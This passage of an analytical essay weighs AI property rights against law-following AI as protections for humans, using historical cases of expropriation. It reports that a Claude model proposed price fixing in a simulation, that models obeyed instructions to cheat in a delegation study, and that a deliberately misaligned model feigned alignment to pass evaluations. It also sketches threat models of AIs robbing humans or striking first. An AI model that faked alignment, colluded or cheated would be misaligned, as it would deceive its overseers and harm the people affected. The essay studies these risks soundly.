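German Jews had even more in common with their neighbors. They had full legal equality throughout the country by 1871 and owned houses, shops and shares under the same laws as everyone else. In 1938 the Nazi government ordered them to register their property and banned them from running shops. From 1941 the state took the property of the Jews it deported. Other Germans kept their property, and many bought Jewish businesses cheaply.

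Assadi's answer to such cases, given on AXRP, is that Andrew Jackson's treatment of the Cherokee came from racism and made no economic sense, because tribes farther west learned never to trust the United States. He says much the same about Hitler's wish for land in eastern Europe. AI systems that calculated coolly might act differently. Still, nearly 70 years of shared property law did not protect German Jews once a government decided to exclude them.

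He also argues that conquerors rarely take everything. Spain made the Aztec royal family into nobles, and the British let many Indian princes keep their lands. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the Mongols, persuaded them to tax the people of northern China instead of turning their fields into pasture. But the nobles and princes helped run conquered countries, and the Chinese farmers paid taxes on what they grew. Humans living on dividends would not be useful to a conqueror in either of these ways.

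Sharing one legal system beforehand would probably help, mainly because human and AI property would become mixed. If both held shares in the same firms through the same registers, nobody could easily attack human wealth separately. The German government needed a special decree to find out who owned what. An A-corp, by contrast, would keep a public record of its human owners, which would help anyone who wanted to rob them as much as it would help a court.

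### Agents that refuse illegal orders

The second proposal relies much less on AI systems' self-interest. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to be loyal to their owners only within the law and to refuse illegal orders from anyone. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman." They would start with high-stakes uses such as government, and with core constitutional and criminal law. The law would place duties directly on the agents without having to give them any rights.

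Earlier scholars thought programmers would have to translate each statute into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that today's models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, much as a lawyer does.

A law-following agent doesn't obey out of fear, so Salib and Goldstein's objection that punishment can't deter an AI that already expects deletion doesn't apply here. Such agents would replace the enforcement that humans could no longer supply, doing for the town what Hart expected of human officials. If a court ordered the polluting factory to stop, the agent running it would shut it down, even if the shareholders told it to carry on. If that agent disobeyed, the agents at the bank would freeze the firm's account, and those at the power company would cut off its electricity.

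These layers help only if they can fail separately. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of wrongly ignoring the order. If the factory, the bank and the power company use unrelated systems, all three will fail together about once in 8,000 cases. If they all run copies of one model that reads the order the same way, they might fail together once in 20 cases.

### Whose law?

A law-following agent must know which authority to obey when authorities conflict. In 1832 a law-following jailer in Georgia would have had to choose between a state statute and the US Supreme Court. The British officials whom Howarth and Stark interviewed disagreed about a similar question. Training an agent would settle such questions in advance, so whoever controlled the training could decide that a minister outranks a judge. Laws also conflict between countries. An AI might manage a factory in a country that had banned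 the factory's fumes while running on computers in a country that still allowed them.

The agent also needs to know what counts as obeying. Suppose the penalty for too much smoke is \$50,000 a day and the factory makes \$80,000 a day by running without filters. Many human managers would pay the penalty as a business expense and keep polluting. An agent would do the same if it treated the penalty as a fee, but it would stop the plant if it treated the limit as a ban. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid some of these problems by concentrating on the most basic laws, but the laws that protect a town's air are usually less basic.

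Building AI to obey the law offers no protection when the law itself harms humans. In 1971 law-following agents would have stopped the payments to India's princes as promptly as they would have obeyed the Supreme Court the year before. In 1938 they would have registered Jewish property. Human officials sometimes delay enforcing a cruel law or refuse a cruel order. General Xu refused to lead his troops into Beijing in May 1989, two days before the government declared martial law. A law-following general might also have refused then, but he would probably have gone once martial law was declared.

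A constitution can bar ordinary majorities from changing some rules. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and AI agents could refuse to carry out one that did. A country could protect human voting rights or a minimum income for humans in the same way. But its citizens would have to choose well the first time, because agents that enforced such a clause would also stop later generations from correcting it.

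### Checking that they obey

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, partly resembles O'Keefe's proposal. It points out that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many helpers, and asks Claude to refuse as a human helper might. It compares this to an employee refusing to break antitrust law. Six months later, Claude Opus 5 recognized the antitrust problem in the vending simulation and then proposed fixing prices anyway. This result is not encouraging, though no owner had ordered the model to fix prices and the cartel was imaginary.

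Köbis and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They had people and language models report die rolls or taxable income for someone else, who could tell them to cheat. The models were much more likely than the people to obey an instruction to cheat fully. A warning against cheating reduced this but usually didn't stop it. The models are now old, and developers had not trained them for this task, so the experiment is better evidence about the need for such training than about whether it can work.

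Even if an agent breaks no law in $n$ independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate of violations is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be about 0.3%, so an agent that made a million decisions could break the law about 3,000 times each year.

This calculation assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately built a misaligned version of Claude, which decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. A police force of such machines might follow every court order for years and then stop when a particular government took office. Inspectors would have to examine the machines' training and internal workings as well as their behavior. They would probably need help from other AI systems, which they would also have to check.

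### Does obedience make property rights unnecessary?

The three versions need quite different things to be true.

| | Rights based on trade with humans | Rights based on secure property | Law-following AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why AI systems would hold back | They profit from dealing with humans | They fear for their own property | Developers trained them to |
| What humans must contribute | Work or goods that AI systems want | Nothing | Laws that protect them, and reliable tests |
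| With a single dominant AI | Works while it needs humans | Fails | Works if the training did |
| Main way to fail | Humans run out of things to sell | AI systems rob humans without alarming one another | The training fails, or the law changes |

If developers could reliably train AI to obey the law, AI property rights would add little to human safety. Filan similarly argued to Assadi that anyone who can train an AI to hand over its wages can presumably train it to do whatever else they want. Assadi agreed that his proposal would be pointless if such control were guaranteed forever.

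But he doesn't expect it to last. He told AXRP that the first systems will probably be fairly easy to align, and that later ones will drift away from their values. Developers will make many kinds of AI and copy some far more than others, and a system's values aren't stored in a separate file that anyone can carry over unchanged. He imagines humans gradually shifting from relying on alignment for their safety to relying on property rights.

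Law-following systems could slow this drift by refusing to help build lawless successors, provided that building them was illegal. But they would have to be very good at recognizing such successors. If each new generation has a 1% chance of carrying a serious flaw that its predecessors miss, the chance of avoiding any such flaw over 50 generations, or 25 years at two generations a year, is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. Given that risk, Assadi is right to want a second line of defense.

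It is less clear that his two periods fit together. If the first AI systems handed all their wages to their makers, as he suggests they might, they would own nothing and have no stake in secure property. The long shared history of ownership that he thinks the Tasmanians lacked would never begin. His second line of defense would exist in time only if companies let obedient systems keep some of their earnings before anything forced the companies to. The systems would also have to care about keeping their earnings, and a developer who wanted a perfectly obedient agent might well try to train it not to care.

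Property rights could also help enforce the law on AI systems that had drifted from their training to obey it. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with savings has something to lose, so a court can fine it like any company. A country might therefore train its AI systems to obey the law and fine those that didn't. But it would have to rely on systems that still obeyed the law to collect the fines.

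Mistakes would also be easier to reverse with law-following AI than with AI property rights. If a government required too strict an obedience to the law, it could relax the rule for the next model. But if it regretted giving AI systems property, it would have to take it back from owners who might by then be running the banks and the army. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that expected this would have a strong reason to attack first. This favors starting with law-following AI while people can still tell whether the training works, and granting property rights cautiously.
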